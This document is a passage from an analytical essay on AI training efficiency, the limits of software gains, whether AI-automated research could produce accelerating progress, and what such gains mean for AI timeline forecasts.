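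That is 5.4 times fewer steps, but each step contains many Muon steps on the simplified model. The researchers treat ordinary Muon with small batches as the upper bound on how well their method can do. All the methods used batches far above their critical size. A better optimiser might therefore let a developer with plenty of chips finish much sooner, but the experiment doesn't show that it would use fewer FLOP.

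### Which gains multiply

Gains in MFU, productive time and the share of compute used for final runs multiply. Reaching the three practical targets gives 1.5 × 1.09 × 2, or 3.3 times the training compute, and reaching the hard limits gives 28 times. This assumes that improving one factor doesn't change the other two, which may not hold if the developer has to spread a bigger final run over more chips.

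Improvements in learning overlap more. Both *pretraining progress is mostly data* and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that combining separately measured changes gave only about 70% of the expected gain, on a logarithmic scale. The best figures in the table for optimisers, architecture and data multiply to 7, which the same discount would reduce to about 4. Multiplying that by the 3.3-fold gain in training compute gives a total of roughly 13-fold. This estimate is generous, because the 2.5-fold gain from data was measured on tests that the filter had targeted.

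A change in learning can also affect how efficiently a training run uses its hardware. A sparser model may lower MFU, which offsets part of its saving in FLOP. A better optimiser can raise MFU. Khona and colleagues point out that an optimiser's stability with very large batches determines how many chips a run can spread across before communication slows it down.

The gain from asynchronous generation applies only to reinforcement learning. In Beam's case, that stage took about two-thirds of the chip time, so doubling its speed would make training 1.5 times faster overall. If the developer measures MFU over the entire reinforcement learning cycle, the idle chips already lower that figure, so adding the gain from asynchronous generation to the gain from higher MFU would count the same improvement twice.

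### How a person's learning compares

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 120,000 times as many.

The gap in computation is much smaller. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that adds up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, took about 500 times the brain's total. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives a guess of 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP for a frontier model of 2026, or 1,300 times the brain's total. Beam's pre-training took less than four times the brain's total.

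The brain's speed is the least certain number here. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, Grok 4 used only five times as much computation as a person, but if the brain runs at 10¹³, Grok 4 used 50,000 times as much.

On the central assumption, a brain performs about 3×10¹⁵ FLOP per token of language it takes in by adulthood, while Beam's pre-training used about 1.4×10¹¹ FLOP per token. People are far more efficient with text than with computation, so a training method that copied them might greatly reduce the data needed but reduce the compute by much less.

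### Objections to the comparison

Evolution may have done part of the learning before birth. Patel objects that the genome is too small to contain a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or less than a gigabyte at two bits each, whereas Beam's parameters fill a terabyte in a 16-bit format. A commenter on *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* argues that evolution was more like a search for good network designs, settings and reward functions than like pre-training. If so, evolution corresponds to a developer's experiments, which the comparison also leaves out.

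Adults can learn a new skill quickly because they already know so much. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 minutes when the researchers disguised its objects. Such prior knowledge is a good reason not to compare a teenager's driving lessons with a network trained from scratch. It is a weaker objection to comparing lifetime totals, because those include the years of earlier experience.

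People also learn from sight and action. The same essay estimates that a 12-year-old's eyes have sent about 2.4×10¹⁵ bits to the brain, 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. But most of that data is repetitive, as the writer Gwern argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), and an image may hold only as much information as a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Patel puts a child's whole sensory experience at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far less than Beam's text. People born blind or deafblind receive much less of this data, yet their general intelligence is normal. Choosing what to explore could in theory greatly reduce the data a learner needs, but Gwern notes that children often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

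A stronger objection is that models know far more facts than any person, so part of their extra data goes into breadth. Even small, old language models predict text better than people do, which requires learning many details that nobody needs for ordinary tasks. Patel accepts that models learn more widely but finds that they also need a lot of data for narrow skills. Developers pay hundreds of experts to produce examples of a single skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. However, a model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example in its prompt. Models learn slowly mainly when training has to change their parameters.

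The brain's size could partly explain why it needs so little text. It has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and larger models need less text to reach a given loss. But under the revised Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would need about a seventh as much text as the best-proportioned model with the same loss. Patel gets about a tenth using the original constants. If the formula holds for models that large, size alone can't explain a 120,000-fold gap.

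### Forethought's estimate of the limit

Davidson and Houlden, writing for Forethought, estimate how much software could still improve once AI can do all AI research. They assume that training the first such system takes 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the compute they attribute to a human lifetime. They allow for this ratio to be anywhere from 100 to a million. They then guess how much more efficiently than a person AI could learn.

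| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological limits on the algorithm | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
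| Direct exchange of information between AI copies | 3 to 10 times |

These gains multiply to between about 10⁴ and 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10¹⁰ because some of the gains may overlap. Including the gap between the first such system and human learning gives a total of 10⁶ to 10¹⁶. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) starts from a model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP and arrives at 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹².

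The largest factor in the table is the least convincing. It comes from treating the brain as a model with 10¹⁴ parameters trained on only a billion pieces of data, then using the Chinchilla rule to calculate how much compute longer training would save. But by the revised formula, such a learner would predict no better than a model with 300 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens. A person is far more capable than that, so the formula evidently doesn't describe brains. Without this factor, the possible gain over human learning is roughly 10³ to 10⁹, before allowing for overlap.

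Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the other factors are guesses too. In a LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, the estimate's author agreed that the uncertainty about the limit is much wider than the range in the model. The paper also notes that gains this large would be unprecedented in AI. The best historical case it cites is a 100-fold improvement in three years.

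A gain of 10¹⁶ here means that a fixed amount of training compute could achieve what would otherwise take 10¹⁶ times as much. It doesn't mean that the compute needed for a fixed capability could fall by that factor. If training an AI that can do AI research took 10²⁸ FLOP, a 10¹⁶-fold reduction would leave 10¹² FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a millisecond and which is almost certainly too little. Davidson and Houlden expect savings at a fixed capability to run out well before they reach that factor.

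### Whether large gains await discovery

Steven Byrnes describes two schools of thought in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. One, which Byrnes loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, holds that practitioners quickly get close to the best efficiency possible with their approach, data and hardware. The other expects a very large number of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together improve efficiency by orders of magnitude.

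Byrnes leans towards the former because better learning algorithms have added little since the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The NanoGPT speedrun is evidence for the opposing view, since its nearly thirtyfold gain came from a long series of mostly modest improvements. Some of those improvements may not work in larger models, however.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data. Patel adds that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, which fits this explanation because rivals can copy data, but not training tricks, through a model's public outputs. If data has driven most of the progress, developers may also have had little need to search for better algorithms, and the modest gains from algorithms are weaker evidence of how many remain to be found.

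A different approach could also have a different ceiling from today's. Byrnes expects a future, more brain-like kind of AI to need only about one gaming GPU to train and run at human level. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that training would take at least a thousand times more computation than that, because most known ways to learn from less data use more computation. One of its examples is EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of how a game works and uses it to plan ahead. After the equivalent of two hours' play, it beat the human score in 15 of 26 Atari games. But in Private Eye, which requires long exploration, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for people.

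Some discoveries save both data and compute. The same essay describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers first trained a language model on 160 million tokens of patterns produced by simple artificial rules. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one trained from scratch. Starting with the patterns also worked better than starting with ten times as much web text. Few people would have predicted these results, which suggests that other gains that require little compute may have gone unnoticed.

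Evidence for an undiscovered learning algorithm like the brain's is weaker. Gwern observes that none of the biologically plausible learning rules proposed so far clearly beats backpropagation, and that the transformer was still a relevant baseline seven years after its invention. Gwern proposes training enormous models at very high learning rates on small, varied datasets, but considers this proposal unlikely to be right.

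Byrnes's best argument, made in the comments on the sample-efficiency essay, is that no known general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, videos and books, then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author partly agrees, but sees a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Even if that guess is right, this large saving in data would require a much bigger model, one that needs more than a thousand times the memory of a Tesla's onboard computer.

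## Whether AI can find efficiency gains faster

Finding the remaining efficiency gains takes research, and AI systems already do part of it. If better software makes those systems better at research or cheaper to run, each gain could lead to the next one sooner. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much research can speed up without more chips.

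### Gains AI has already found

The clearest examples are improvements to kernels. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose programs and automatic tests to select the best. It found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that this made the kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1%. The work took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of engineers' time.

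The overall saving is small because the kernel was a small part of the work. Making it 23% faster removes 19% of its running time, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training, and no speedup of it could have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve also sped up one implementation of FlashAttention by up to 32.5%. The payments company Klarna had a larger gain, using AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Klarna's software may have had more room for improvement than Google's.

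All of these gains come from using hardware better, so they have a ceiling. In the 100,000-chip example, an MFU of 100% would multiply training compute by only 2.5. Writing kernels also suits AI unusually well, because a program can quickly check a new kernel's output and time it, whereas a new optimiser or data filter needs training runs at several scales to show whether it helps.

### Agents in the research teams

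OpenAI's figures cover a wider range of work. In November 2026, the company estimated how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that runs models for users. Monitoring can directly increase productive time, since catching a fault early wastes fewer chip-hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise since March may not be due to better agents alone.

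An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), put agents' total working time in mid-August at 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Little of that time went into high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the compute available to researchers had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than such counts suggest, because the work that agents can't do takes up a growing share of the time. For example, if agents could do half of a project instantly, the project would finish only twice as fast.

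METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, and its main measure was an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

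The estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The index also measures capability as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from more efficient training.

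Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks make agents look far more capable than they are at real research. One extrapolation from benchmark scores implies that the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times what OpenAI's internal data shows, which would put the real figure at about 12 minutes. Such a gap is compatible with METR's result, because an agent that often fails at long tasks can still speed up research if people can spot its failures easily. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, where models do best.

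### The returns parameter

AI agents that doubled the pace of research once would bring forward gains that people would have found anyway. Sustained acceleration requires a feedback loop, in which better software leads to more research, which leads to still better software. Economists summarise the strength of that loop with a parameter, r. Every doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, which means efficiency doubles if r is 1 but rises only 1.41-fold if r is 0.5.

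Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives r from a standard model of innovation:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency and E is research effort at a given moment. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets with more researchers, and is below 1 if they partly duplicate one another's work. θ is a constant, and r is λ/β.

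Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises with A if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Comparing one doubling with the next gives the same result. If λ is 1 and r is 2, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But the AI researchers supply research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If r is 0.5 instead, each doubling needs four times as much research as the last and takes twice as long. The table shows the effect over ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000-fold, if the first one takes three months.

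| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 256 years |
| 0.83 | 2.3 times | 1.15 times | 5.1 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 1.6 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 10 months |

If r is slightly below 1, progress would slow only gradually and could still be fast for years. If r is above 1, the model predicts infinite efficiency at a finite date, so something the model leaves out would stop the process before then.

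### Estimates of r

Epoch AI's best data comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each change improves its play, and Epoch AI converted those improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the true value exceeds 1.

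The central estimates were all above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. But each rests on a single data point, an average rate of improvement over several years, and none is statistically distinguishable from 1. The model also requires a measure of how efficiently finished AI researchers run, whereas the computer vision figure measures training efficiency and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much data a system needs. An estimate for the whole US economy is much lower, at about 0.3.

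Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses more confidence that r exceeds 1. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought estimates that AI software efficiency doubles about every six months, and finds that the number of human researchers has probably grown more slowly.

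Both parts of that ratio are uncertain. If efficiency improves at the 1.6-fold a year found in the controlled experiments on small models, it doubles every 18 months. In that case, r exceeds 1 only if research effort takes more than 18 months to double. Measuring effort by the number of researchers also leaves out the chips they use. If experiment compute is the effort that matters, and it has grown fivefold a year like frontier training compute, then r is 0.86 even with Forethought's six-month doubling time for efficiency.

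### Too few chips for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, but the simple model includes only their thinking. If a developer had a million AI researchers and the same number of chips as today, most of those researchers might be waiting for results.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula economists use for production, known as CES (constant elasticity of substitution):

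Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 at today's levels. α is the weight on compute, which Forethought sets at 0.5. The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits Y.

With ρ at −0.2 and K fixed at 1, the formula becomes Y = (0.5 + 0.5L^(−0.2))^(−5). As L grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero, so the bracket falls towards 0.5 and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. Under these assumptions, no number of AI researchers, however clever, could make progress more than about 30 times as fast as it is now. The table applies the formula to other values.

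| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No maximum |

A 30-fold pace would still fit two and a half years of progress into a month. But 30-fold is the maximum at today's level of difficulty, and the maximum falls as ideas get harder to find. With fixed compute, a negative ρ therefore eventually ends any acceleration, whatever the value of r.

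Economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit the speed-up to between 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to −0.4. Forethought objects that these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. These estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

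Forethought also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed input also grows. A sceptic could reply that only experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs count. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet progress didn't slow.

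That history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of researchers and the total compute for smaller experiments were growing at the same time. The answer to the dispute depends on how well small runs predict the results of large ones, and they are less reliable predictors for new methods than for familiar ones.

Forethought gives the most weight to another reply, that some improvements may not need expensive experiments. AI researchers could build better tools around existing models, or start a cycle in which models produce better training data for their successors. DeepSeek's task-building agents already work partly this way. This route also uses chips, because models must generate the data and train on it, but it relies less on large test runs.

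Forethought concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, and that the exact value within this range makes little difference until research labour has grown enormously. Judging by the table, it matters sooner, because with 1,000 times the labour the pace is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

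Evidence from inside the companies suggests that chips are already scarce. OpenAI names compute as a limit that may become more important as others ease. When it restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, the chips allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by using more chips for other models. In a survey, OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would hypothetically sacrifice to keep the best coding agents. The median answers were 30% of the team's chips or 40% of its staff, so losing a given share of compute seems to hurt more than losing the same share of people.

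METR, in contrast, observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A twofold acceleration is also too small to test the theory, because every value of ρ in the table implies that four to five times as much research labour would double the pace.

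### Gains that need larger training runs

Another obstacle is that part of the measured progress came from old inventions that save more compute as training runs grow. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers would lose that source of gains and have to rely on new inventions.

Without growth in compute, r could fall below 1. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts past progress at 21,400-fold (14.4 doublings) with growing compute and 155-fold (7.3 doublings) with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, based on the scaling experiments in the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If the research effort was the same in both cases, r was about half as large without growth in compute. A measured value of 1.5 would then become about 0.76, and progress would gradually slow instead of accelerating. The example probably exaggerates the loss for a frontier developer,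 whose compute would stop growing at a much larger scale and who could look for inventions suited to that scale.

Scale dependence also makes the shortage of experiments worse. If an improvement shows its value only in large models, small experiments will miss it, and running more of them on the same chips helps less. Better data and post-training may depend less on scale. The fixed-chip scenario tests whether software alone could drive an acceleration, but in practice developers buy more chips every year, and larger training runs would allow gains that a fixed stock of chips prevents.

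### Dividing research among many workers

Even with plenty of chips, a larger research force may not be able to work on everything at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from how producing ideas differs from producing goods. A second factory doubles output by doing the same thing as the first, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing.

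The standard model partly allows for this through λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. But a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast, and in the model extra researchers never stop helping. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements one after another.

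AI research has similar chains of steps. Each of the roughly 470,000 steps in Beam's pre-training could start only after the previous one finished. Forethought replies that better algorithms can shorten training too. A run that takes three months would take nine days if it needed a tenth as many steps. But researchers have to find those algorithms first, and some of the savings described in earlier sections reduce the arithmetic per step, not the number of steps.

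Coordination is the other difficulty. A million AI researchers have to choose different problems, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Copies of one model share biases, so many of them may try the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods that allow many researchers to work usefully at once. Systems that coordinate teams of agents are one example. The effective amount of research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology, and the outcome depends on how fast the technology improves:

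- If it keeps pace with the supply of researchers, the standard model still holds, and r decides the outcome.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the software itself, progress still accelerates, but less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI agents have some advantages over human researchers here. A new copy starts with everything the original knows and can read other agents' code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together. Developers could also train agents to think more differently from one another. More intelligent agents with better judgement about which experiments to run could speed up research without any increase in their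 number. These advantages don't establish where the ceiling is, and Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied it.

### Experiments that could tell these views apart

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each team gets in a fixed time. This would show at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Every team should start from the same program, so that a large team doesn't look unproductive because earlier teams already found the easy improvements.

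The experiment should vary the number of chips as well as the number of agents, because progress would level off as the team grows under either Trammell's limit or a shortage of compute. If a large team that has stalled speeds up when it gets more chips, it was short of compute for experiments. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely poor coordination or steps that have to happen in sequence. The test would also have to be large. With ten times as many agents, the CES formula predicts progress 2.4, 2.8 or 3.2 times as fast for ρ at −0.4, −0.2 and 0, and random variation could easily hide such differences. With 1,000 times as many, the predictions are 4.9, 10 and 32 times as fast.

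The same contest could provide a better estimate of r. Agents' work, including failed attempts, is easy to log in tokens and chip-hours, so researchers could plot efficiency against cumulative effort on logarithmic scales and read r from the slope. They could also test for scale dependence by applying the agents' improvements to larger models. Testing one improvement at every power of ten from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP takes about 1.1×10²² FLOP, a tiny fraction of a frontier run. Compute multipliers that grow with scale would mean that software progress depends on larger training runs, while shrinking multipliers would mean that the agents have mostly been finding improvements that mainly help small models.

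Results from a contest with 124-million-parameter models may not carry over to frontier research, so data from AI companies would matter too. OpenAI has proposed that developers publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up their research. The most useful indicators would report agents' work and experiment compute separately, because both have been rising at OpenAI and either could explain a record number of experiments.

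## What efficiency gains do to forecasts

An efficiency gain brings a capability forward by less time than its size suggests, because effective compute is already growing fast. If training compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer that makes training 1.5 times as efficient then gets about two months ahead of the trend.

### From multipliers to months

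Suppose the best models have effective compute E and a milestone needs M. If effective compute grows G-fold a year, the milestone arrives after t years, when E × G^t = M. Solving for t gives

t = ln(M/E) ÷ ln G

A one-off efficiency gain multiplies E by g, which shortens the wait by

time saved = ln g ÷ ln G

The time the gain saves doesn't depend on E or M, so it is the same whether the milestone is near or far. The date still depends heavily on M. With G at 15, two forecasters whose estimates of M differ by a factor of 1,000 will disagree about the date by two and a half years.

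| One-off gain | Example | Time saved if G is 15 | Time saved if G is 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Raising MFU from 40% to 60% | 1.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 3.3 times | Practical targets for MFU, productive time and the share for final runs | 5.3 months | 7.1 months |
| 10 times | The estimated gain from early reasoning models | 10 months | 14 months |
| 28 times | Hard limits for the same three hardware and allocation losses | 15 months | 20 months |

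These gains change the forecast date only if they exceed the trend. G already includes the usual yearly improvements in optimisers, architectures and data, so the forecast already assumes further improvements of that kind, and they don't change its date.

A lasting change in the rate of progress affects forecasts more than a single jump does, and its effect grows with the size of the gain being forecast. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, raising software progress from 3-fold to 10-fold a year cuts the time to a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute from 3.4 years to 2.1. The same change saves five months on a 10-fold gain and more than two and a half years on a million-fold gain. Forecasters therefore need to know whether a burst of progress was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

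### What the conversion assumes

The formula treats a tenfold gain in efficiency as equivalent to ten times as much compute. That is true by definition on the measure researchers used to estimate the gain, but it may be false for the milestone being forecast. A data filter that halves the compute needed to reach a given score on science questions might save none on long programming tasks.

The gain and the growth rate must also refer to the same measure of capability. Epoch AI finds that the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year on its combined benchmark scale. With the slope of 0.168 that Ho and colleagues estimated, this corresponds to 36-fold annual growth in effective compute. A tenfold gain measured on those benchmarks would then save less than eight months instead of ten.

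The size of an efficiency gain can also depend on the scale of training. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. With G at 15, we would estimate a saving of about two weeks from the small test and six months from the large one.

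Finally, the formula holds G constant. If AI speeds up its own development, G rises, and each later one-off gain saves less time.

### Cotra's 2020 forecast

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is the best-known forecast built on this logic. Cotra used biological comparisons, including the brain's computation, to estimate how much training compute a transformative AI system would need, then projected when a developer could afford it. The median date was around 2050.

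Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, a gain of 1.26-fold to 1.41-fold a year. Epoch AI's later study of language models found a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Between 2020 and 2026, Cotra's rates would give a total gain of 4-fold to 8-fold, and Epoch AI's about 480-fold. If compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow a million-fold in 11 to 12 years at Cotra's rates and in 7 years at Epoch AI's. By 2022, Cotra had moved the median forecast to about 2040.

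### The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027

Newer forecasts estimate the requirement from the performance of AI systems instead of from the brain. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, first predicts when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's preferred method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is to set the effective compute for this milestone by extrapolating how much AI speeds up engineers. The forecasters track the speed-up minus one, so if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast, three doublings would take them to 2, 3 and then 5 times as fast.

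The group has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to roughly 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the coding milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

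The largest revision came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the research milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

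Their main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive earlier forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. At that pace, effective compute grows 100-fold a year instead of 15-fold. If training compute still grows fivefold a year, software progress must have risen from 3-fold to 20-fold a year.

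Lifland and colleagues compare several methods.

| Method | Date for AI that can replace the best researchers |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| The recent pace of progress continues without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

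The full model's date is later if the simulations must also match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Several of the methods rely on data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

Critics accept that Anthropic sped up but dispute the reason. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread the blogger still adds to, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's models showed a similar change in late 2025. Each company may have sped up once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

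dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. A jump is a one-off gain, so extending it into the future as a yearly rate would make the forecast too early.

These objections weaken the February date most, because it depends on AI having caused the speed-up. The July and September dates depend only on the recent pace continuing, whatever caused it.

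### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI has since published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which analyses the pre-training loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research in a model released around March 2026, close to where the trend bends. It could then scale up quickly with chips it already had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise notes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If gw is right, the long-run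 average is a better guide than the recent slope. Over the four years, loss fell by about 0.05 a year, roughly a third of the recent rate.

The chart also can't show how much effective compute grew. GPT-4.5's loss was about 3% lower than GPT-4o's. Under the 2020 scaling law, that corresponds to less than twice the compute, although GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4. The law evidently doesn't apply to OpenAI's code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same plot against training FLOP, which would help separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods.

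### If chips grow more slowly

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs can grow faster than chip sales only temporarily, if developers give them a larger share of the chips. The table shows how long a 1,000-fold gain in effective compute takes at different growth rates.

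| Software progress per year | Training compute grows 5-fold | Training compute grows 2.5-fold | Training compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3.3 years | 5.0 years | 14.7 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6 years | 3.4 years | 6.3 years |
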